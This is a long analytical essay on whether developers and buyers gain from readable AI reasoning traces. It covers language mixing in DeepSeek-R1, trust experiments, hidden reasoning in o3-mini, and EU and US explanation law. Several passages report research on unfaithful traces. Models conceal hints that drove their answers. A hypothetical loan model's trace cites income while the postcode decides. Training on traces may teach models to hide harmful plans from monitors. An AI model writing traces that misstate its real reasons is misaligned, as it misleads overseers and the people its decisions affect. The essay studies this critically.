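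Wang and colleagues tested how the choice of language affects accuracy by giving logic puzzles in six languages to three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. While a model was reasoning, they blocked every token outside a chosen script, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, restricting the reasoning to the question's script left accuracy about the same. For Hindi puzzles, restricting it to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44 to 115 percent. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles also rose when the models reasoned in Latin or Chinese script. Allowing both scripts at once did no better than allowing one.

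This suggests that a model gains from reasoning in a language it knows well, and that switching between languages adds little. It would also explain why the model did better on the Chinese exam questions when it reasoned in Chinese. But the experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because a model restricted to the Latin alphabet can still mix English with French.

To look for a cause, the same researchers converted the numbers in the models' intermediate layers into the tokens they most resembled. When the largest model worked on a Hindi puzzle, these tokens were mostly in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. The Latin share rose in both the layers and the written trace as the puzzles got harder. If a model works internally in something close to English, making it write in Hindi adds a translation step, and the Hindi trace may not be the more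 faithful one.

Wang and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Xie and colleagues, who found that responses without language mixing were more accurate on logical reasoning tasks. Problem difficulty may explain part of this difference. Models mix languages more on hard problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so mixed responses could be less accurate even if mixing did no harm.

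A company whose users mostly write in English or Chinese would therefore probably lose little performance by banning language mixing in its models' reasoning. The clearest evidence of a larger loss is the 5.6-point drop on MATH500, but that came from restricting models after they were trained.

### Other languages cost more

A trace written in a single language is still useless to a customer who doesn't read that language. Keeping the reasoning in the customer's language is a harder problem, and R1 did not solve it. Guo and colleagues report that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese, and they planned to address this in later updates. Wang and colleagues measured a mixing score for R1 of 0.02 on English puzzles and 0.48 on French ones.

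Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, show why it is hard to keep a model reasoning in one language. They used DeepSeek's training algorithm to train small models on grade-school mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean or Ukrainian. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters started out reasoning about the Ukrainian problems almost entirely in Ukrainian. By the end of training, only 0.3 percent of the words in its reasoning were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen by 17.1 points. It switched to English between training steps 100 and 250, when its accuracy also rose sharply. The same model, trained on the Chinese problems, kept 94 percent of its words in Chinese. A smaller Qwen model went on reasoning in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose by only 4.9 points.

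When Park and colleagues added DeepSeek's language reward, the Llama model kept reasoning in Ukrainian, but they reported that the reward lowered accuracy by almost 5 to 10 points. Training on harder problems makes models more likely to switch to English. The Qwen model mostly stayed in Korean when it trained on grade-school problems alone. After training that included harder problems, only 2.1 percent of its words on MATH500 were Korean, and its accuracy there was 46.7 percent, compared with 25.7 percent after training on grade-school problems alone. The run with harder problems was twice as long, which may explain part of the difference.

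Better training can recover much of the lost accuracy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used for its ablation and trained it on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Their reward is much stricter than DeepSeek's. If the software detects the wrong language or a second language in the reasoning or the answer, the attempt scores −1, even if the answer is correct. An attempt in the right language and format scores:

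accuracy × (1 + alignment)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A separate language model rates alignment from 0 to 1 by comparing the attempt's intermediate results with those in the trained model's own English reasoning on the same problem. A correct attempt with an alignment of 0.7 therefore scores 1.7.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting model M-Thinker. They tested it in ten languages, including five that they had not trained it on, and compared it with other versions of the same model:

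| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Responses fully in the question's language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 25.6% | 58.6% |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 18.2% | 65.4% |
| Also given a small reward for language | 75.1% | 58.6% |
| M-Thinker after one round | 96.9% | 58.9% |
| M-Thinker after two rounds | 95.5% | 65.0% |

After one round of training, the version trained for language consistency was still about 6.5 points less accurate than the version trained only for accuracy. A second round nearly closed the gap, but the accuracy-only version did not get a second round and might also have improved with one. A 1.5-billion-parameter M-Thinker was still about 5 points behind its accuracy-only counterpart after two rounds. The software that enforces the rule also fails to detect some switches between languages. Human reviewers found mixed languages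 in 7 percent of the larger model's responses and 29 percent of the smaller one's.

The small language reward in the third row follows a design by the French developer Mistral, so DeepSeek is not the only company to have tried one. But customers' demand for reasoning in their own language may not lead a developer to give up several points of accuracy. The developer's engineers and automated monitors can work with English reasoning about a Thai question, so only the customer needs it in Thai, and a translation may be enough. Zhang and colleagues note that translating and summarizing English answers is already standard industry practice, although it requires extra models and computation.

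DeepSeek's choice is therefore evidence that a commercial developer will give up a little performance for readable reasoning in its main languages. It is only weak evidence about whether the same developer would give up 5 or 10 points of accuracy, as much as Park and colleagues' smaller models lost. DeepSeek released R1 without solving the problem in other languages.

### What DeepSeek was buying

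In the supplement, DeepSeek calls its motive for the readable starting examples "primarily product-driven". Users found the reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it read like someone thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, so DeepSeek's examples taught R1 to write "I" more often. The team also wanted to avoid mixed languages because they make responses harder to understand and users less satisfied. For the non-reasoning samples in the later training set, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting.

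These changes made the traces more pleasant to read, but they are not evidence that the traces became more faithful. DeepSeek warned that the human style could lead users to trust the model too much. It said the vivid reasoning mainly reflected DeepSeek's design choices and did not mean the model had acquired human-like intelligence. If customers reward this style, a developer can satisfy them without learning anything about how the model reached its answer.

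Another part of R1's training could have made the traces less monitorable. In the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added rewards from models that graded helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward also depended on the trace. Korbak and colleagues warned that a model trained this way may learn to leave a harmful plan out of the trace instead of giving it up, and the customer would see clear, consistent English in either case.

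## Whether seeing the reasoning makes users trust and choose a model

DeepSeek gave R1's reasoning a conversational style because it thought users would like it. If users trust a model more when they can watch it reason, and pay for models they trust, then every developer has a commercial reason to show readable reasoning. Experiments mostly support the claim that seeing the reasoning increases trust. But developers could also gain that trust by showing text that isn't the reasoning that produced the answer.

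### Two meanings of trust

Trust can mean willingness to rely on a model, which people show by accepting its answers and using it again. It can also mean well-placed trust, which is relying on the model when it is right and rejecting its answer when it is wrong. The trust people report can differ from how they behave, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that human-factors researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice.

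A seller can profit when users rely on a model more, even if they get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without seeing the reasoning, a user can't tell which answers are right and accepts 60 of them, 48 right and 12 wrong. One way of showing the reasoning makes every answer more convincing, so the user accepts 75, of which 60 are right and 15 wrong. A second way makes mistakes easier to spot, so the user accepts 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones. The first display increases use by a quarter, but a fifth of the accepted answers are still wrong. The second cuts that share to a twentieth but leaves use at 60 answers, so a seller whose revenue grows with use would pick the first.

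This could backfire if users later discover the mistakes, as a programmer does when code crashes. But the people who rely most on the reasoning often can't check an answer any other way, so they are the least able to punish a seller for misleading them.

### What happens when people see the reasoning

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. Participants judged candidates on education and experience, saw a model's recommendation, and made a final choice. In the second half they also received a rating of each candidate's personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them the model did not have this rating. Some participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others read a short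 or a long account of its reasoning.

In the second half, people agreed with the model 77.3 percent of the time without the reasoning, 81.3 percent with the short account and 81.7 percent with the long one. They should have overruled it more often, because the researchers had designed the task so that people with the extra rating were more accurate than the model. The rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points among those who saw the short account and 15.0 points among those who saw the long one. In the first half, when the model was more accurate than the participants, those who saw its reasoning deferred to it slightly more and did slightly better, so their smaller gains may come partly from a higher starting point.

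The accounts in this experiment were tidied versions of reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they resembled the summaries that companies show customers. The long account persuaded people no more than the short one. By contrast, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without any gain in accuracy. Both results could hold if length affects how sure people feel more than what they decide. In that case, a few paragraphs would give a seller most of the extra reliance that comes from showing reasoning.

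Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared a raw trace with a summary directly. They recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different alongside the answer:

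| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Summary of R1's trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
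| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 6 points with the answer alone, 15 with the summary and 21 with the raw trace. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces persuade people without informing them.

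This is the best experimental evidence that a seller could gain by showing the full text, since the raw trace scored higher than the summary on both kinds of trust. It is still weak evidence, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and the trace's 9-point lead amounts to about nine judgments. The trace also did not help people catch wrong answers, and they found it less helpful than the summary.

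People may not choose the format that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5 solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a planted mistake. Participants found the faulty step 95.5 percent of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning and 57.1 percent of the time with a format that set out a plan first. They also raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of correct solutions in the step-by-step format and 19.2 percent in the plan-first format.

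Yet 26 percent of participants (13 people) preferred the format with a plan, and 22 percent (11 people) preferred the plain steps. That difference is too small to show that users favour the worse format, and participants rated the plain steps highest for how much they would rely on them. But a large difference in usefulness had almost no effect on which format people said they liked best. The solutions were also only about four steps long, so there is little reason to expect readers to do as well with thousands of tokens.

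Helping users check a model can reduce their trust in it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks a model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. Its 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface but relied on it about as much. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study, most participants linked trust to understanding the reasoning better, but some became more doubtful when they saw a model repeatedly hesitate and check itself. A seller worried about such users has a reason to edit out the hesitation.

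### How many users read the reasoning

No developer appears to have published how many users open the reasoning panel or how long they spend reading it. OpenAI has come closest, with figures for how many people use reasoning models at all. Sam Altman posted in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 percent to 24 percent (quoted in Willison 2025).

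These figures are upper limits on how many users read the reasoning, since some who had it presumably ignored it. Even after the increase, 93 percent of free users had no reasoning to read on a given day. Before GPT-5, the LessWrong participant's guess that 1 percent of users debug with traces would have been too high for free users.

In early 2026 Anthropic began hiding the reasoning display in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that "most people don't look at it", but gave no figure. Hiding the display also made the tool respond faster, because Anthropic no longer had to generate summaries of the reasoning. Users could turn the summaries back on in the settings.

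Some users objected. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that a director at the chipmaker AMD linked the change to a decline in the tool's performance on complex work. Cherny replied that the change affected only the interface, not the model's reasoning. Anthropic's decision suggests that even a summary may not be worth its small drawbacks when few people read it. A setting that restores the summary is an easy way to keep the users who want it.

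Users of Asta, an AI tool for scientific research, clicked on the evidence cited in its reports 27 percent more often by their fourth query than on their first, according to logs analyzed in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). So interest in checking evidence can grow with experience, at least among people doing research. The same may not hold for reasoning traces, which come from the same model as the answer and so aren't outside evidence as cited papers are.

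In the same logs, reliability appears to have a bigger effect on whether people return. Only 10 percent of new users who ran into a serious error came back, compared with 53 percent of those whose first query succeeded.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini

None of these experiments asked people to pay for a model or choose between models at different prices. The closest thing to a market test took place in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January with its full reasoning trace visible, and at the end of that month OpenAI launched o3-mini with its reasoning hidden. *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that two other competitors to o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ-32B-Preview, also showed users their reasoning.

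On 6 February OpenAI began showing free and paid ChatGPT users a more detailed account of the reasoning, instead of only a high-level overview. The account was still a rewritten version. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "These aren't the raw CoTs."

An OpenAI spokesperson said the change would give users "more clarity and confidence" in the model's responses, iClarified reports. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said users had told it that understanding the reasoning "helps build trust" in the answers. OpenAI kept the raw trace hidden, saying it was hard to understand.

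Brown also wrote that when OpenAI briefed people before releasing its first reasoning model, watching the reasoning live usually convinced them that it was important. This suggests that visible reasoning helps sell a model, but it is an insider's recollection of product demonstrations, and people may stop watching once the novelty wears off.

Press reports put more weight on competition. *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025) describes the change as a response to pressure from rivals, including DeepSeek. Kowatek's *OpenAI responds to DeepSeek competition with detailed reasoning traces for o3-mini* argues that hiding the reasoning became a disadvantage once R1 and other open models showed theirs. ITdaily's *OpenAI shows clearer thought process of its o3-mini model* reports that OpenAI withheld the full steps for competitive reasons, as it did with o1.

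OpenAI evidently saw some value in showing more of the reasoning, since it did so within a week of launching o3-mini, but it also thought a better summary would be enough. TechRadar reports an almost immediate backlash from users, who accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. But if many customers had left because they couldn't see the full reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not still show only summaries.

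It is much harder to tell how much the visible trace contributed to R1's popularity, because R1 was also cheap and anyone could download and run it. OpenAI was under pressure on price and openness too. It marketed o3-mini as a more affordable model, and TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Altman had recently said the company was on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research. Showing users a longer summary of the reasoning was probably OpenAI's easiest response, because it didn't require cutting prices or releasing a model for download.

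R1 is free to download, so a company could separate these causes by offering it to all its customers at the same price, but showing the trace to a random half and a summary to the rest. It could then compare how many customers in each group stayed and how much they used the model. No such trial seems to have been published.

### When a pleasant account is not the real one

In the experiment on R1's exam answers, one group read R1's actual trace, and another read an argument for the answer that a different DeepSeek model had written afterwards. People accepted about as many answers with the later argument as with the trace, 66.0 percent against 64.5. They said the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for the trace, even though it had played no part in R1's reasoning. If customers wanted the reasoning that really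 produced the answer, they should have trusted the made-up account less.

Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw each answer on its own rated those with unfaithful and genuine explanations as equally trustworthy. Customers usually can't compare explanations either, because a product shows them only one account of the reasoning.

Displayed text can make users trust a chatbot even if it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about habits they wanted to change and feelings they found difficult. For some participants, the chatbot displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before each reply. The message said only that the chatbot aimed to be emotionally supportive, or to give expert guidance based on evidence. The researchers generated the advice with the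 same prompt in every condition. Participants found the chatbot warm and caring when it displayed the supportive messages, and trustworthy and competent when it displayed the expert ones. Without a message, it seemed unengaging and seemed to make little effort.

Users do punish some flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text, together with its reasoning. They had planted one kind of error in most of the reasoning, and asked people whether they noticed an error and how far they would trust the system, on a scale from 1 to 7:

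| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People lost much of their trust in a model when its reasoning contained contradictions or invented details, so a seller has a reason to remove these errors. Missing steps, the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models, reduced trust much less, and most people overlooked them. Trust mostly tracked agreement with the model's verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Confident wording lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording, but it didn't change trust.

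A trace that omits the hint that led to its answer is probably even harder to catch than one with these missing steps, because its argument can still be complete.

A seller can therefore win much of this trust by having a separate model write a clear and consistent account, whatever the original reasoning looks like. Such an account could also be useful. In the exam experiment, the group that accepted the fewest wrong answers read arguments for and against, which a model wrote after R1 had answered.

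## What business customers and regulators mean by an explanation

A bank seems more likely than a chatbot user to pay for a model's real reasoning, because it has to answer to customers, regulators and sometimes a court for what the model decides. The chatbot user may be content with a pleasant account that a second model wrote afterwards. But companies use "explanation" to mean several different things, and a reasoning trace supplies only some of them.

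### Four things a company may want

A company that asks for an explanation may want the reasons for a single decision, which it can pass on to the person affected. It may want an audit record of what the model received, what it produced, which version was running and who approved the result. It may want evidence that the system works in general. Or it may mainly want someone to hold liable when something goes wrong.

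A reasoning trace gives the reasons for a decision only if it accurately describes how the model reached it, though it can read like reasons either way. It is more useful as an audit record, because a log has to show what the model wrote, and a trace does that even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. However, OpenAI and Anthropic give customers only a summary of the trace, so customers can file only the summary.

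A bank would test whether a system works in general by running it on thousands of past loans and comparing its decisions with what happened to the borrowers. A model that writes no reasoning can pass this test. Reading a sample of reasoning traces may reveal faults the test missed, but it can't replace the test.

A company that wants to hold someone else liable for a model's mistakes needs insurance or a contract in which the seller accepts responsibility. A reasoning trace might help show whether a bank's instructions or the vendor's model caused a mistake, but this is of little use unless someone has agreed to pay for the damage. Demand for such protection is probably growing. American Banker, a trade newspaper, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave large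 gaps. Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker, so it has a financial interest in reporting such gaps, and a percentage this large usually means that the starting number was small.

### A loan refusal with the wrong reason

Suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to assess loan applications. An applicant earns €32,000 a year. The model's trace works out her monthly repayments, concludes that her income is too low and recommends refusal. The bank then changes one detail at a time and runs the application again. It runs each version 20 times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The results, which are invented, look like this:

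| Income | Postcode | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| €32,000 | The applicant's own | 19 |
| €38,000 | The applicant's own | 18 |
| €32,000 | A district across the river | 2 |

Changing only the postcode reverses the decision, yet the postcode appears in none of the 60 traces, which all discuss income. The bank also needs the middle row to know whether a higher income alone would have reversed the decision.

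Nothing in the trace looks wrong. The applicant does earn €32,000, and the repayments are calculated correctly, so a compliance officer would probably approve it. The applicant believes it too, so she takes on extra work, raises her income to €38,000 and applies again, but gets another refusal. She also never learns of her best ground for complaint, which is that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different districts. Depending on the country, she might have a discrimination claim.

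The bank is now exposed both because it has given a customer a false reason and because it has been lending on a basis that nobody there approved. If it has filed thousands of similar traces, a claimant's lawyer can compare them with a rerun of the model.

The closest evidence comes from tests, described in *Reasoning for No Reason*, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it followed about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. A postcode on a form is a less conspicuous influence than a planted hint, so these rates may not apply to lending.

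A candid trace could also be used against the bank. If the model wrote that people from this district tend to default, the bank would get an early warning, but a claimant could cite the trace as a written admission. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer a model that writes down less of its reasoning, which weakens the assumption that business customers always want to see more.

### What the law requires

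The main legal rules require an explanation, a log or a test, but none requires a readable reasoning trace. Companies can decide how to produce what the rules require.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies | What a readable trace could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Tell people how an automated decision used their data | Since 2018 | Possible reasons, which the company must check |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Build the system to log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 | An extra entry in the log |
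| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Give business users what they need to interpret the output | December 2027 or August 2028 | One aid to interpretation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | December 2027 or August 2028 | Material for the overseer, who may trust it too much |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | August 2026, perhaps with no effect until December 2027 | A first draft of the explanation |
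| US Regulation B | State the specific principal reasons for refusing credit | In force | Possible reasons, which the lender must check |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Validate and monitor models | April 2026, not binding | Nothing directly, since it excludes generative AI |

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted that phrase in February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.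 An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information to understand the refusal.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the decision would be enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

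A raw trace would probably fail this standard by itself, because it can run to thousands of tokens and is close to the step-by-step description that the court considered inadequate. A short summary would also fail if it gave income as the reason for a decision based on postcode, because the explanation has to cover what the company actually did. The three-row table in the loan example comes much closer to what the court suggested, and the bank can produce it without reading a trace. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the aim is for the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision.

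A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. A developer that keeps its reasoning traces secret might therefore have to show some of them to a judge, even if it never shows them to customers.

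The duty can also fall on the company that supplies a score. The law firm Arthur Cox cites the CJEU's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which treats the score itself as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A firm that sells credit scores produced by a language model could therefore owe explanations to people who are not its customers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's heaviest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems used in listed sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed areas include credit scoring, according to *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their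 design changes significantly, so a bank that installs a system in 2027 may have little to do to comply.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for business users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such features could argue that it has nothing to describe, though it would still have to meet the general transparency requirement.

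*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires automatic logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but they don't have to include reasoning text.

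The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, using whatever tools are available, and to override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A reasoning trace could be one of their tools, but it could also make the bias worse, as the model's reasoning did in the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang.

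These duties fall on whoever puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. That may be a bank or a software company that built the system on another company's model. The model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would then face the demand only indirectly, when the builder asked for help meeting its obligations.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives individuals their own right to an explanation. If a business relies on a high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can ask the business for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, the postcode is one of those elements. BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

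It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Even then, the right may add little, because it applies only where no other EU law provides such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the view that it will remain secondary to the GDPR.

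### American credit and banking rules

US lenders already have to give more specific reasons than many European companies do. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

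Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, including insufficient income for the amount requested. A lender may not tick the closest item if it used a different factor. In the loan example, a clerk who relied on the trace would tick the box for income and send the applicant an inaccurate notice. A notice that correctly named the postcode could satisfy the rule in a few words, with no trace attached.

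The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes how a bank can examine a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it over time. Where a model's theory is hard to examine, the bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others, so it can choose a check that doesn't explain individual decisions. The guidance also acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but says the bank should still validate the product.

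A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore reasoning models. Banks must still choose suitable controls for these systems, but the guidance doesn't specify them. The guidance isn't enforceable, though supervisors can still act on unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so a later rule might require more.

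### Does a trace count as an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reasoning trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. It is insufficient because it may be unfaithful. A network does much of its work in parallel, so a trace that sets out one step after another leaves things out. Models also sometimes make a mistake in the trace and then give the right answer without acknowledging the correction. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that about a quarter treated it as a way of interpreting the model.

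They consider traces helpful for communication and do not want people to stop using them. But they want anyone who relies on a trace for an important decision to verify it first, for example by changing an input and checking whether the answer changes as the trace implies. The bank did this when it changed the postcode.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the usual hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. Any short text about a large computation has to omit something, so leaving out a hint does not prove that the rest of the trace is false. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, more than half of the traces that the hint test flagged for some models counted as faithful on other measures. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

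This reply is a persuasive criticism of the test, but it helps the bank less. A notice that omits the main reason for a refusal breaks the American rule whether researchers call the trace unfaithful or incomplete. The finding about room to reason also suggests that cutting reasoning tokens to save money could remove from the trace some of the factors that a lender needs to disclose.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict what the model will do when details of the case change. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the observer's unaided accuracy and perfect prediction. For an observer who predicts 70 out of 100 altered cases correctly unaided, closing 20 percent of the gap would raise that number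 to 76. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models, including stronger ones, so an explanation from an unrelated model may leave out useful information.

But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were egregiously misleading. At that rate, a bank that refused 10,000 applicants a year would give 500 to 1,500 of them a badly misleading reason, without knowing which ones. The study also looked at models' explanations of their answers, which may not match their raw traces. Its results support using such explanations to learn how a model tends to behave more than they support relying on any one of them in a letter to a customer.

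The cost of checking gives a rough idea of what a faithful trace would be worth. Suppose the bank tests ten factors for each refusal, with 20 runs per factor at 5 cents a run. Each test then costs $10. If the bank could rely on the trace and test only one refusal in ten, it would save an average of $9 per refusal, far more than the trace costs to produce. No developer can yet offer traces that reliable. Until one does, a cheap opaque model has an advantage here because reruns cost less.

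### What buyers say they want

Surveys show that businesses worry about explainability but often buy without it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British regulators, surveyed financial firms in 2024. Among firms using AI, 46 percent said they only partly understood the technology they used, and 34 percent said they understood it completely. Yet 81 percent used some method of explaining it. The most common methods rank inputs by importance or estimate how much each input changed the result, and neither requires a written trace. Most of the systems were not language models, so firms may rely more on text as they adopt language models.

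In a 2024 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, 40 percent of respondents saw explainability as a key risk of generative AI, but only 17 percent were working to reduce it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported the same year that only 1 percent of the business leaders it surveyed named price as a concern when choosing generative AI applications. On its own, that result suggests vendors could charge for explanations, but it reflects what buyers said during early adoption, and businesses have since complained about the cost of running models.

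None of the three surveys asked buyers to choose between a readable model and an opaque one that was cheaper or more accurate, so they cannot show how much buyers would pay for readability. Contracts are better evidence because they bind the supplier. The EU's voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI, first published in 2023, require the supplier to help explain individual outcomes, including the key factors behind each outcome and the changes to the input that would have led to a different one. A supplier could meet that requirement by rerunning altered applications, as the bank did, even if its model's reasoning never appeared as text.

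## Finding faults: readable reasoning as a tool for developers

A programmer can look for the cause of a fault by changing one detail at a time and rerunning the product, as a bank can rerun a loan application to find the reason for a refusal. But the programmer must first guess which detail matters, and a readable reasoning trace can improve that guess. Engineers at the company that developed the model see the whole trace, but outside programmers see only as much as the company allows.

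### A step that needed more room

nostalgebraist's switch from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with a task at work that o3-mini could almost do. The model often failed at one part that looked easy, even with its reasoning effort set to "high". OpenAI's programming interface returned none of the reasoning, so nostalgebraist had no way to see why.

Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same day. Its interface returned the reasoning trace and let customers limit the trace's length. nostalgebraist read traces written under different limits and quickly found that Claude could do the difficult part only when it had enough room to write out the whole procedure. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens a model has used, so nostalgebraist compared o3-mini's count with the number Claude needed and concluded that o3-mini had been writing too little.

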